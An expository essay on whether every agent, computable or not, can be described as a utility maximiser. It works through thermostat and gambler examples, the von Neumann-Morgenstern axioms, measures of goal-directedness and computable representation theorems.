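# Agents with uncomputable or infinite utilities: whether they can exist, and what follows for utility-based models of agency

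## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers and firms, and some writers on artificial intelligence use them to reason about machines that don't exist yet. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a person, a chess program or, on a generous reading, a thermostat. People disagree about whether every agent has a utility function, partly because they disagree about what it means to have one.

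Tim Tyler, a writer on machine intelligence, claimed in discussions on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong around 2010 and 2011 that any computable agent has a utility function. An agent is computable in this sense if some program could turn the same observations into the same actions. Tyler added that, as far as anyone can tell, the whole universe is computable. On this view, an agent without a utility function would have to be one that no program could imitate, or one that is infinite in some way, and nobody has evidence of either.

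The argument for the first statement is that if a program can reproduce what the agent does, a second program can use it to score the agent's possible next actions, give the top score to the one the agent would take, and then take that action. An early draft by Daniel Dewey asserted that any agent can take this form. In a newsgroup post of 25 April with the same title as Dewey's finished paper, *Learning What to Value*, Tyler (2011) ranked that paper among the most important he had recently come across. The second statement relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the thesis that a universal computer can simulate any physical process.

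If the first statement is true, the utility model can fail only for uncomputable agents, and it may not fail for any agent. An uncomputable agent still does one definite thing in each situation, so we can define a function that gives that action the value 1 and every other action the value 0, even though no program can calculate it. Finding an uncomputable agent would therefore not be enough to refute the claim, because computability matters to it only if a utility function has to be something one could write in a programming language.

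Tyler, posting as timtyler, wrote of hypercomputation (any process that computes what no program can), "There's no evidence for it - and nor will there ever be." He also seems to have regarded the hypothesis as untestable, which weakens his point, because if no test could reveal a hypercomputer, we would lack evidence whether or not such machines existed. There may still be good reasons to ignore the idea, such as simplicity, but they are separate from the lack of evidence.

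### Utilities and gambles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility with a walk and an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60 per cent. A walker who takes the umbrella ends up dry but encumbered whatever the weather, an outcome with utility 5. A walker who leaves it at home gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry with free hands if it does not (utility 10). The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

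EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, so the theory recommends it.

When there is no risk, any utilities in the right order lead to the same choices, but when outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the utilities matter too. If "encumbered", "wet" and "free" have utilities 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. The only changes sure to preserve choices under risk are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them.

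Ranking gambles by their average utility needs a justification. Over many repetitions the average is roughly what one gets, but Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, points out that this is no reason to use the average for a choice made only once. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand. Someone who values each life equally and maximises expected utility takes the gamble, because it saves ten lives in expectation, even though it has a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. Carlsmith thinks the better argument comes from theorems showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks gambles by expected utility.

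### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best known of these theorems in 1944. It concerns an agent that compares gambles two at a time. A gamble is a probability distribution over a set of outcomes that all the gambles share, and Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* uses the same definition. The theorem assumes that the agent's comparisons meet four conditions, called axioms.

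- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, likes P at least as much as R.
- Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, mixing the same third gamble into both at the same odds does not change the preference.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

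An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

Continuity lets an observer work out an agent's utilities from its preferences. Suppose the worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the agent finds a gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as having that outcome for sure. A walker with the utilities 0, 5 and 10 rates carrying the umbrella as equal to a 50 per cent chance of free hands. For a walker with the utilities 2, 4 and 8, the figure is one third. The forecast gives a 40 per cent chance of a dry day, which is too low for the first walker but high enough for the second, so the first takes the umbrella and the second doesn't.

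### Two ways to be a utility maximiser

The theorem assumes an agent that already has preferences over a fixed list of outcomes. It doesn't specify where the preferences come from or who chooses the list, which allows a much easier way of being a utility maximiser. Carlsmith imagines a trader who pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. The trader ends up with an apple again, three dollars poorer. If the outcomes are apple, orange and pear, no utility function fits, because orange would need a higher number than apple, pear a higher number than orange, and apple a higher number than pear. But a utility function does fit if each outcome includes the time of the swap. The trader then prefers an orange at the first swap to an apple at the first swap, and a pear at the second to an orange at the second, and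 these preferences don't form a cycle.

An agent is a utility maximiser in the behavioural sense if its behaviour maximises any utility function at all. It is a utility maximiser in the axiomatic sense if its preferences over gambles on a fixed set of outcomes obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Neither sense requires the agent to calculate anything, only to act as a calculating agent would. The fruit trader is a maximiser in the behavioural sense, but not in the axiomatic sense when the outcomes are just fruit. A short program could reproduce his behaviour, so uncomputability is not the reason he fails to meet the axiomatic definition.

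The behavioural sense is easy to satisfy. A rock, in another of Carlsmith's examples, maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to just sitting there. Knowing only that the rock has a utility function doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Wynroe, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that one can fit a utility function to behaviour by dividing the outcomes finely enough, but objects that doing so removes nearly all the predictive content that people want from the theorems when they argue about dangerous AI.

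Carlsmith responds to the rock example by separating two questions. The first is whether a physical system has preferences over given alternatives, and how anyone could tell. The second is whether every set of preferences fits expected utility, and circular preferences show that the answer is no. The first question is harder, and he offers a thought experiment rather than a theory. Suppose a man who twitches uncontrollably likes best a world in which he twitches in exactly this way. Given one button that creates such a world and another that creates a world where he is sane and healthy, he would not reliably press the first, but would twitch until he hit one or the other.

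That seems right about the twitching man, but other cases are less clear. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want jam next. This looks inconsistent if the only outcomes listed are "peanut butter" and "jam", and it is plainly fair to add the previous meal to the list. Adding the date to the trader's fruit changes the list in the same way. The axioms can't determine when such additions stop being fair, so any verdict in the axiomatic sense is relative to a list of outcomes that somebody has to defend.

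### What a program cannot compute

A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input. The standard example of an uncomputable function, from Alan Turing's work of 1936, is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H's answer is that it stops, and stops if H's answer is that it loops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

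An agent with uncomputable behaviour is easy to describe. Given a numbered list of all programs, the agent sees a number n and presses the left key if program n ever stops and the right key if it does not. The agent's response to each number is well defined, but no program can give the same response for every n.

To be uncomputable, though, an agent must face infinitely many different situations. If it could only ever meet finitely many, a finite table would cover its behaviour, and a program could look up each response. That table exists even if nobody knows how to fill it in. For the same reason, a deterministic agent with a fixed, finite number of internal states is always computable. But a computable agent need not have finitely many states, because Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, define what is computable and have an unlimited tape to write on.

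A utility and the history it is assigned to may not fit inside a computer, because a utility is a real number and a history, the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations, may never end. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes what computing a utility could mean in such a case. The program receives a margin of error and has access to an endless string of true-or-false entries that describes the world. It must print a fraction within that margin of the true utility, and then halt.

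A program that halts has read only finitely many entries, so it would give the same output for any other history that agrees on those entries. If a utility function is computable, a finite part of the history must therefore determine the utility to within any chosen margin of error. Mathematicians call a function with this property continuous (the axiom above uses the word in a different sense). Frank_R, a forum commenter who had doubted that computable utility functions are always continuous, changed his mind and gave a short proof along these lines.

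Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at every step, and its utility is the sum of the rewards with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The rewards after step ten can add at most 1/1024, so the first ten determine the utility to within 0.001. Now suppose the utility is instead the long-run average of the rewards, in histories where that average exists. Even the first million rewards don't narrow down its value, since a million zeros can be followed by ones forever. No program can compute this utility, even roughly. A utility can also be uncomputable when finitely many steps are enough to approximate it. If the weighted sum counts the reward at step n only when program n halts, the first ten steps still determine the total to within 0.001, but working out which rewards count would require solving the halting problem.

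An agent can have an uncomputable utility function and still behave computably. Suppose the agent that cares about its long-run average repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. It pulls the first lever forever, which a one-line program can do. The same behaviour also maximises the weighted sum, which is computable. Showing that a utility function is uncomputable therefore leaves open whether any agent's behaviour is uncomputable, and whether a computable utility function would describe that behaviour just as well.

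### Four things called infinite

"Infinite" can refer to several different things here, and a finite brain rules out only one of them. Participants in the LessWrong exchanges spent little time on infinite cases, arguing that brains are finite and that nothing in human behaviour suggests they store anything like an infinite number.

The agent's machinery may be infinite, with unlimited memory, unlimited internal states, or the ability to complete infinitely many steps. This is the meaning that fits the remark about brains.

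Histories may be endless, and an ordinary agent may care about what happens in all of them. If such an agent adds up its rewards without discounting later ones, one good a day forever and two goods a day forever both total infinity, so it can't use the totals to tell which is better. A defender of the utility model in those exchanges proposed maximising over T years and letting T grow, and also brought up the eventual heat death of the universe. Letting T grow gives an answer when one plan pulls ahead and stays ahead, as two goods a day does, but not when the best plan keeps changing as T grows.

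Utilities may be unbounded, meaning that every outcome has a finite value but the values have no upper limit or no lower limit. A rule that awards one point per paperclip is unbounded and easy to program. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers agents whose hypotheses about their environment include all computable functions. It shows that if such an agent has an unbounded utility function, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof needs some further assumptions, one of which de Blanc concedes may not be plausible. The infinity comes from the agent's values and beliefs, and the rule that assigns the values can still have a finite description.

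Finally, an agent may have an infinite priority, a preference in which one good outweighs any amount of another at any odds. For example, someone might compare options by the chance of survival and consider money only to break ties. This person would not accept the slightest extra risk of death for any amount of money, which violates the continuity axiom. Choosing this way takes only two comparisons, which a pocket calculator could make. An exemption from the utility model for agents with infinite machinery would therefore not cover this agent.

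## A thermostat rewritten as a utility maximiser

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. It is finite, and a two-line program can reproduce its behaviour. If every computable agent has a utility function, a thermostat must have one, and it should be possible to write it down.

The early draft of Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gives a recipe for rewriting an agent as a utility maximiser. The paper compares several designs for machines far more intelligent than people, one of which chooses its actions by applying a utility function to its history of actions and observations. Dewey wanted to show that all agents of this design share some characteristic behaviour, but he couldn't, because every agent can be written in this form. His proof takes any agent A and gives a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one A would have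 taken at that point, and utility 0 otherwise.

Suppose the thermostat takes three readings, of 18, 19 and 21 degrees. There are eight ways to set the heating over the three steps, and the table gives the utility of three of them.

| Heating at 18, 19 and 21 degrees | Steps that match the thermostat | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | all three | 1 |
| on, off, off | first and third | 0 |
| off, off, on | none | 0 |

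The other five also contain a mismatch, so they get 0. An agent that maximises this function must turn the heating on at 18 degrees, because turning it off would make a utility of 1 impossible. The same is true at each later step, so the maximiser does exactly what the thermostat does. It needs no beliefs about the weather or the boiler, because copying the thermostat guarantees a utility of 1 whatever happens in the room.

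Tyler had reached much the same result a year earlier. Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, granted that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle represent a person's preferences, but doubted that this was the most useful model of a person. Tyler replied that the function need not be complex, because one can wrap any program that already models the agent:

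1. Give the program the agent's observations and note which action it selects.
2. List all the actions the agent could take at this moment.
3. Assign utility 1 to the action the program selected and 0 to all the others.
4. Take the action with the highest utility.

For a thermostat at 18 degrees, the list has two entries, "on" with utility 1 and "off" with utility 0. For a person, Tyler had in mind something like a list of voltages for every motor nerve fibre, which is enormous but works the same way.

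Other participants objected that utilities belong to outcomes rather than actions. Tyler answered that an agent controls only its actions, and physics determines the rest. He conceded that the wrapping leaves open whether a person maximises *expected* utility, and said he had not meant to imply any particular set of axioms. The thermostat is a utility maximiser in the behavioural sense, but it never chooses between gambles, so the axiomatic sense doesn't apply unless somebody invents the preferences for it.

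### Uncomputable, endless and random behaviour

Dewey's construction also covers uncomputable agents, such as the one that presses the left key when program n halts and the right key when it doesn't. These agents therefore fit the utility model in the behavioural sense. Tyler's wrapping, however, needs a computable agent, because its first step is to run a program.

Endless histories cause a different problem, because Dewey's recipe then gives even a thermostat an uncomputable utility function. A program that halts has read only part of such a history, so it can confirm that the actions have stopped matching the thermostat's, but never that they will match forever.

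The fault lies in the all-or-nothing scoring, and a weighted sum repairs it:

U(h) = m₁/2 + m₂/4 + m₃/8 + …

Here mₙ is 1 if the action at step n is the one A would have taken given the history up to that point, and 0 otherwise. If A is computable, so is the utility function, because a program can check each match by working out what A would have done, and the weights shrink as they did in the discounted sum of rewards. In the three-step example, the thermostat's own sequence has utility 7/8, and the sequence with a mismatch at the second step has utility 5/8. Over an endless history the highest possible total is 1, and only an agent that matches A at every step reaches it. Matching now never prevents a match later, so the maximiser faces no trade-off.

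The weighted sum also works better after a mistake. Suppose the relay sticks once and the heating stays off when it should have come on. Under Dewey's original function, the utility is now 0 whatever happens next, so a maximiser has no reason to prefer one later action over another. Under the weighted sum, the maximiser still gains utility by doing what the thermostat would do from then on.

No such repair makes the key-pressing agent's utility computable. Consider a history in which the agent first sees the number n and presses left. From then on it sees only the number of a program that plainly halts, but it presses right every time. All these later actions are mismatches, so the sum is 1/2 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program that could calculate the sum even roughly would therefore solve the halting problem.

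Agents that act at random are harder to fit. Imagine an agent that goes left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent of the time in the same situation, with nothing in its history to settle which. There is no single action that it "would have taken". If both actions get utility 1, the agent counts as a maximiser, but so would one that always went left or one that tossed a fair coin. If left gets more than right, a maximiser always goes left. No other choice of numbers helps, because the expected utility of the mixture is

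EU(mixture) = 0.7 × u(left) + 0.3 × u(right)

and an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers that go into it. A utility function can make the agent indifferent, but it can't explain why the frequencies are 70 and 30.

One could instead score whole histories, giving 1 to any in which left makes up 70 per cent of the actions in the long run. The random agent is then almost certain to get the top score, but so is a deterministic machine that keeps repeating seven lefts and three rights. If the randomness comes from something the agent observes, such as a die it looks at before moving, the history can include the roll and Dewey's construction works as before. An ordinary computer program usually generates its random numbers from a deterministic rule and a starting number, so a description of the program that includes both removes the difficulty.

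*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) recalls a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with every system whose outputs we treat as decisions. Dewey's function at least picks out one course of action as best.

### Whether the utility does any work

The most persistent critic in the LessWrong threads thought this made little difference. The wrapped agent runs a copy of the original agent, assigns the number 1 to whatever action the copy chose, and then takes that action. The agent would act the same without the number. The critic called the result a Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Nobody can use such a function to predict an action, because they would need to know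 the action before they could calculate its utility.

When Tyler said that the framework also fits thermostats, this critic asked him to specify a thermostat's utility function. Tyler had given only the mapping from temperature to output. Another participant explained why knowing the utility function would matter more for a person. People can do a huge number of things, so knowing that someone wants to catch a train rules out most of them. A thermostat can do only two things, and anyone who has seen its wiring already knows when it will do each.

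Tyler had several replies. The aim was to prove that a utility maximiser can do whatever the agent does, and without the extra steps the program would not be a utility maximiser. A wrapped model is also barely longer than the shortest model of the agent, so utility models need not be unmanageably complex. Putting different agents in one form lets us apply general theorems and compare a person with a machine. Separating an agent's utility function from its beliefs shows which part of the agent stays fixed and which part the environment changes.

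The first two replies are sound and answer the complexity objection. The other two describe advantages that a good utility model has but a wrapped one lacks. The wrapped thermostat has no separate beliefs, since the whole device is inside the utility function. Comparing the utility functions of a wrapped person and a wrapped machine means comparing the two original programs. One critic likened the wrapping to a new file format that stores the same information in a few more bytes and has no benefit.

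Suppose we add a motor that lets the thermostat open the window. If the system's goal is to keep the room near 20 degrees, we can predict that on a hot day it will open the window when the air outside is cooler. We can't predict this from Dewey's function, because it ranks actions by what the old thermostat would have done, and the old thermostat couldn't open the window.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, revived the argument in 2018. He argued that utility functions can describe the behaviour of everything from robots to rocks, so calling a system an expected utility maximiser gives no cause for alarm by itself. He was responding to some writers who had reasoned that advanced AI systems will be expected utility maximisers and that this tells us something alarming about how they will act.

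One response is that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns *expected* utility, and does rule out some choices once we fix the outcomes and their probabilities. To check whether an argument depends on the theorem, we can imagine that the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to. The theorem should add nothing in that case, so an argument that works equally well there doesn't depend on it. Dewey's construction works equally well there, since its maximiser acts the same way under any beliefs.

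Other responses accept the point and restrict which utility functions count. One proposal allows only functions of the state of the environment, which excludes any that score the agent's own behaviour directly. That keeps "room near 20 degrees" and excludes "acts like this thermostat". The constant function must also be excluded, since it permits everything. The remaining functions constrain an agent only if its available actions lead to results with different utilities. Another proposal is to credit a system with a goal only when doing so shortens our description of its behaviour. Researchers have turned versions of both ideas into measurements.

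### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

The measurements build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett held that the strategy is justified when it helps with prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this into a contest between two kinds of description. A "device" description gives the system's outputs for its inputs directly. An "agent" description gives a goal, and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. An observer who starts out undecided then applies Bayes' rule:

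P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all candidate goals, and D is the same probability averaged over all candidate devices. In the most general version, both averages give an ℓ-bit description a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Orseau and his co-authors informally discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. Go-playing software is easier to describe as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves, can play well without looking ahead, but describing it as a device means listing a vast number of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. The thermostat is on the "knife edge" between device and agent, because "heat when the temperature is below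 the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. An observer would therefore put the probability that it is an agent near one half.

On this scale, Tyler's "barely longer" is a serious disadvantage. The wrapped program predicts exactly the same behaviour as the plain one, but if the wrapping adds 20 bits to the shortest program for the thermostat, the goal description starts with about a millionth of the device description's weight. If a goal description were instead 20 bits shorter than the best device description and predicted just as well, it would start with about a million times the weight.

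Orseau and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each candidate device was a table that determined the next move from the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables if the moves are deterministic. Their method classified some paths as the work of a device and others as the work of an agent, and an agent that occasionally switched from one balloon to another was still classified as an agent.

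The results depend on how descriptions are penalised. If there is no penalty for running time, a device program can include a general-purpose planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner. This limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. If devices are penalised for running time but agents are not penalised for planning, everything may look like an agent. The paper's suggested correction is to double the length penalty on goals, which seems reasonable, but it is hard to show that doubling is the only fair choice.

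MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that leaves description length out. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and it measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it pursues a given goal than if we guess at random. For a single choice among k actions,

MEG = average of log p(action) − log(1/k)

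where p is the probability that the goal-based model gives to the action the system takes. The model makes actions more probable the more expected utility they have, and is otherwise as random as possible. It has one adjustable number for how reliably the system pursues the goal, and we set that number to whatever predicts best.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 80 per cent. The average log probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the reversed goal predicts its movements perfectly. They say that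 anyone who prefers negative scores in such cases can change the sign.

MEG works better for the agent that goes left 70 per cent of the time. The agent scores about 0.08 for the goal of going left, and the model reproduces its frequencies by treating it as pursuing that goal unreliably. But this abandons the idea that the agent maximises anything, and does not explain why the agent is unreliable to exactly that degree.

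MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Two thermostats might switch on and off in the same way, with only one connected to a boiler. If the goal is room temperature, the connected one can score up to 0.69 per decision, while the other scores 0. Dewey's function doesn't distinguish between them, because both do what a thermostat would do.

Yet MEG doesn't rule out Dewey's function. The measure reaches its maximum whenever the system's behaviour is the single best way to pursue the goal, and the weighted sum provides such a goal for any deterministic agent. If that sum is among the candidate goals, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, including the disconnected thermostat. A low score is possible only because someone has first limited the candidate goals, for example to those that depend on room temperature. *The Veto Variable*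 (2026) makes the related point that a high MEG score shows that behaviour comes close to maximising some function, but not that a particular function is the agent's own.

A later paper, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), gives the system a task instead of inferring its goal. It then compares the system's performance with what its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A system can therefore score 1 on a task it completes imperfectly, if its abilities allow no better.

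*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* is more sceptical. It argues that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, but still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things the field needs from mathematicians.

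"Arbitrary" seems too strong for the thermostat. People build thermostats to control room temperature, and an observer who assumes this goal can correctly predict that a thermostat will stop affecting the room if someone cuts the wire to the boiler. With an unfamiliar machine, the observer may not know its purpose or have such a test, and the score then depends heavily on which goals the observer thought to try.

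## A gambler whose preferences a program can list

Unlike a thermostat, a gambler who obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms is a utility maximiser in the axiomatic sense. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees that the gambler has a utility function, but it gives no general method for calculating one. So it seems possible that a program could work out all the gambler's preferences even though no program could compute the utilities behind them.

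With three outcomes, an observer can find the utilities by asking questions. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The middle one has utility 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer offers the gambler a choice between the middle outcome and a mixture of the best and the worst. After each answer, the observer changes the odds in the mixture so that the next answer will halve the range of possible values for the middle utility.

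| Chance of the best outcome in the mixture | The gambler prefers | The middle utility lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | the middle outcome | 0.5 and 1 |
| 3/4 | the mixture | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 5/8 | the middle outcome | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 11/16 | the middle outcome | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 23/32 | the mixture | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

After ten comparisons the range is 1/1024 wide, so the observer knows the utility to within about 0.001. Each further comparison halves the error.

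### Ties

This method fails if the middle outcome is worth exactly 5/8, because the third comparison is then a tie and the program may never finish it. A program that calculates two values more and more precisely will eventually detect any difference between them, but it can't in general confirm that they are equal, because two numbers that agree to a million decimal places may differ at the next. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, study consumers who can compute only what a Turing machine can, and point out that indifference is generally uncomputable even when strict preference is computable.

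The program can get around this by running two searches at once. One collects mixtures that the gambler likes less than the middle outcome, and the other collects mixtures that the gambler likes more. If the middle outcome is worth 5/8, or 0.625, the first search will eventually find a mixture with a 0.6245 chance of the best outcome, and the second will find one with a 0.6255 chance. The program can then stop and print 0.625, even though neither search ever finds the mixture that ties with the middle outcome.

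The program can also ask its questions in successive rounds. In each round, it tests two mixtures, a third and two thirds of the way along the remaining range, and acts on whichever answer arrives first. The middle outcome can't be tied with both, so an answer always arrives, and it removes at least a third of the range. Eighteen rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.001. A near-tie with one mixture doesn't delay the round, because the middle outcome is then far from tied with the other.

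### From three outcomes to uncountably many

Lopez-Wild proves that the same idea works for much larger sets of outcomes. Economists often let outcomes be any real number, such as an amount of money. There are uncountably many real numbers, so no list contains them all, even an endless one. Lopez-Wild has in mind a scientist who wants to predict an agent's choices from its expected utilities, and who needs the utility function itself for that, not just a proof that one exists. He first posted the proof in July 2024, and a version has since appeared in the journal *Synthese*.

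The theorem applies to a computable Polish space. Such a space has a distance between outcomes, and any sequence of outcomes that get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. It also has an infinite list of simple outcomes that come as close as one likes to every outcome, and a program can compute the distance between any two simple outcomes to any precision. For amounts of money, the simple outcomes can be the fractions.

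The gambles over such outcomes form a space of the same kind. A simple gamble has finitely many simple outcomes, each with a fraction as its probability. Two gambles are close if we can turn one into the other by moving most of the probability a short way and only a little of it further. A normal distribution isn't a simple gamble, but we can find simple gambles as close to it as we like.

Lopez-Wild calls a preference "computable continuous" if it meets two conditions:

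- A strict preference survives small changes. If the gambler prefers P to Q, then the gambler also prefers every gamble close enough to P over Q, and prefers P over every gamble close enough to Q.
- One program, given any simple gamble, can list everything the gambler ranks strictly above it and everything the gambler ranks strictly below it.

The program can't list gambles individually, because there are uncountably many. Each entry is a simple gamble and a radius, and covers every gamble within that radius of the simple gamble. No entry covers a gamble exactly as good as the given one, so the definition doesn't require anyone to recognise a tie.

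The theorem states that if a gambler's preferences are computable continuous and obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, some computable utility function represents them. The proof starts with two simple gambles, R and a better one, S, and gives R the value 0 and S the value 1. If q is a fraction between 0 and 1, the mixture with chance q of S and chance 1 − q of R has value q. The program therefore lists exactly the gambles worth less than q below this mixture and exactly those worth more above it.

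Gambles worse than R or better than S need a different comparison. A gamble D is worth less than −1 exactly when the gambler prefers R to a coin toss between D and S, because the coin toss is worth (u(D) + 1)/2. Similarly, D is worth more than 2 exactly when the gambler prefers a coin toss between D and R to S. The program can therefore list the simple gambles above and below any fraction, and these lists determine the value of every gamble to any precision. The utility of an outcome is the value of the gamble that gives it for certain.

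This proof uses only the answers to questions about what the gambler prefers. An observer who could somehow get those answers could calculate the utilities in the same way even if the preferences were uncomputable. So for preferences that meet the other conditions, finding a utility function is never harder than finding out what the gambler prefers.

Lopez-Wild also shows that any two computable utility functions for the same preferences are related by u* = au + b, where a and b are computable numbers and a is positive. If a were instead a positive number that no program can calculate, u* would still represent the preferences. For example, the gambler with utilities 0, 0.7 and 1 could equally have utilities 0, 0.7a and a. In that trivial sense, almost every gambler has an uncomputable utility function. When the preferences are computable continuous, the theorem rules out the more interesting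 case of a gambler for whom every utility function is uncomputable.

### What the conditions leave out

A gambler who always maximises average winnings, however large the sums, doesn't meet the conditions. A one in a thousand chance of a million pounds is close to the certainty of nothing in the sense above, because only a thousandth of the probability has moved, but its average is 1,000 pounds. As n grows, a one in n chance of n² pounds gets ever closer to the certainty of nothing, while its average rises without limit. This gambler prefers ten pounds to nothing, but also prefers some gambles arbitrarily close to nothing over ten pounds, so arbitrarily small changes can reverse the strict preference. Lopez-Wild's proof accordingly treats the utilities as bounded.

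He only partly answers the reverse question of whether a computable utility function always leads to preferences that a program can list. It does if the outcome space is computably compact, meaning that whenever an endless list of regions covers the space, a program can find a point in the list by which the regions so far already cover it. The numbers from 0 to 1 form such a space. The ranges from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on together cover the whole number line, but no finite number of them does, so the line isn't computably compact.

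Compactness matters because it bounds the utilities above and below. Suppose a program has accounted for all but a thousandth of a gamble's probability. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the missing part can change the expected utility by at most 0.001, but without a bound the change could be any size. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the result holds without compactness. His proof uses compactness only to find a bound, so it seems likely that any bounded computable utility function would be enough.

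The gambler in this theorem also knows the odds. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 covers bets on things like elections, where nobody supplies the probabilities, and derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. Lopez-Wild leaves a computable version to future work. His later paper, *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2026), suggests one difficulty, because it proves that no finitely additive probability measures are computable. The term usually refers to measures whose probabilities add up properly for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. An example is a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, where each number has probability 0 although one of them must win. Savage's axioms allow such measures, so a computable version of his theorem would probably need an extra axiom to exclude them.

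### Choices that no program can make

Some older results in economics seem to suggest the opposite. They concern choice functions, which take a menu of alternatives and return the ones the agent chooses. Gerald Kramer showed in 1974 that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can't always pick the better of two alternatives when there are infinitely many levels of preference. Such a machine can respond to what it reads in only finitely many ways, so it eventually gives the same answer for two alternatives it should tell apart.

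In *Recursive Rational Choice* (1981), Lewis set out to extend this to Turing machines, which have unlimited memory. He returned to the subject in *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985). In the 1981 report, the agent has a computable utility function and chooses whatever has the highest utility on the menu. A program can decide whether a given item is on a menu and whether it is among the items chosen. But according to the theorem, for an endless sequence of menus that are all different from some point on, no program can decide which sets of chosen items go with which menus.

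Lewis illustrates this with an agent who prefers larger numbers and faces the menus {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. He concludes that no program can realise even this choice function. That is hard to accept if the menus are given as written lists, since a very short program can return the largest number on one.

The task does become impossible if the agent knows a menu only through a program that tests whether a number is on it. For any program p, let the menu contain 0, together with the number n if p halts after exactly n steps. A program can test whether a positive number is on the menu by running p for that many steps. The menu never has more than two items, but its largest item is 0 exactly when p never halts, so an agent that always chose correctly would solve the halting problem.

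Lopez-Wild's gambler has the easier task of comparing two gambles from their descriptions. Lewis's agent has a computable utility function but must search a menu that may have no known end. Lewis's result is therefore about the difficulty of maximising a utility function, and gives no example of an agent without a computable one. He warns against inferring that computable rational choice doesn't exist, and accepts that other definitions of "realising" a choice function would be reasonable.

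Richter and Wong prove a positive result much like Lopez-Wild's for consumers who compare bundles of goods without gambling. A consumer's preference is computable if a program, given two bundles, confirms that the first is strictly better whenever it is. They show that a preference is computable exactly when it has a computable utility function. The proof matches an infinite sequence of benchmark bundles with the fractions between 0 and 1, giving better benchmarks higher numbers. To find a new bundle's utility, the program searches simultaneously for benchmarks that are better and worse than it, and stops when their numbers are close enough.

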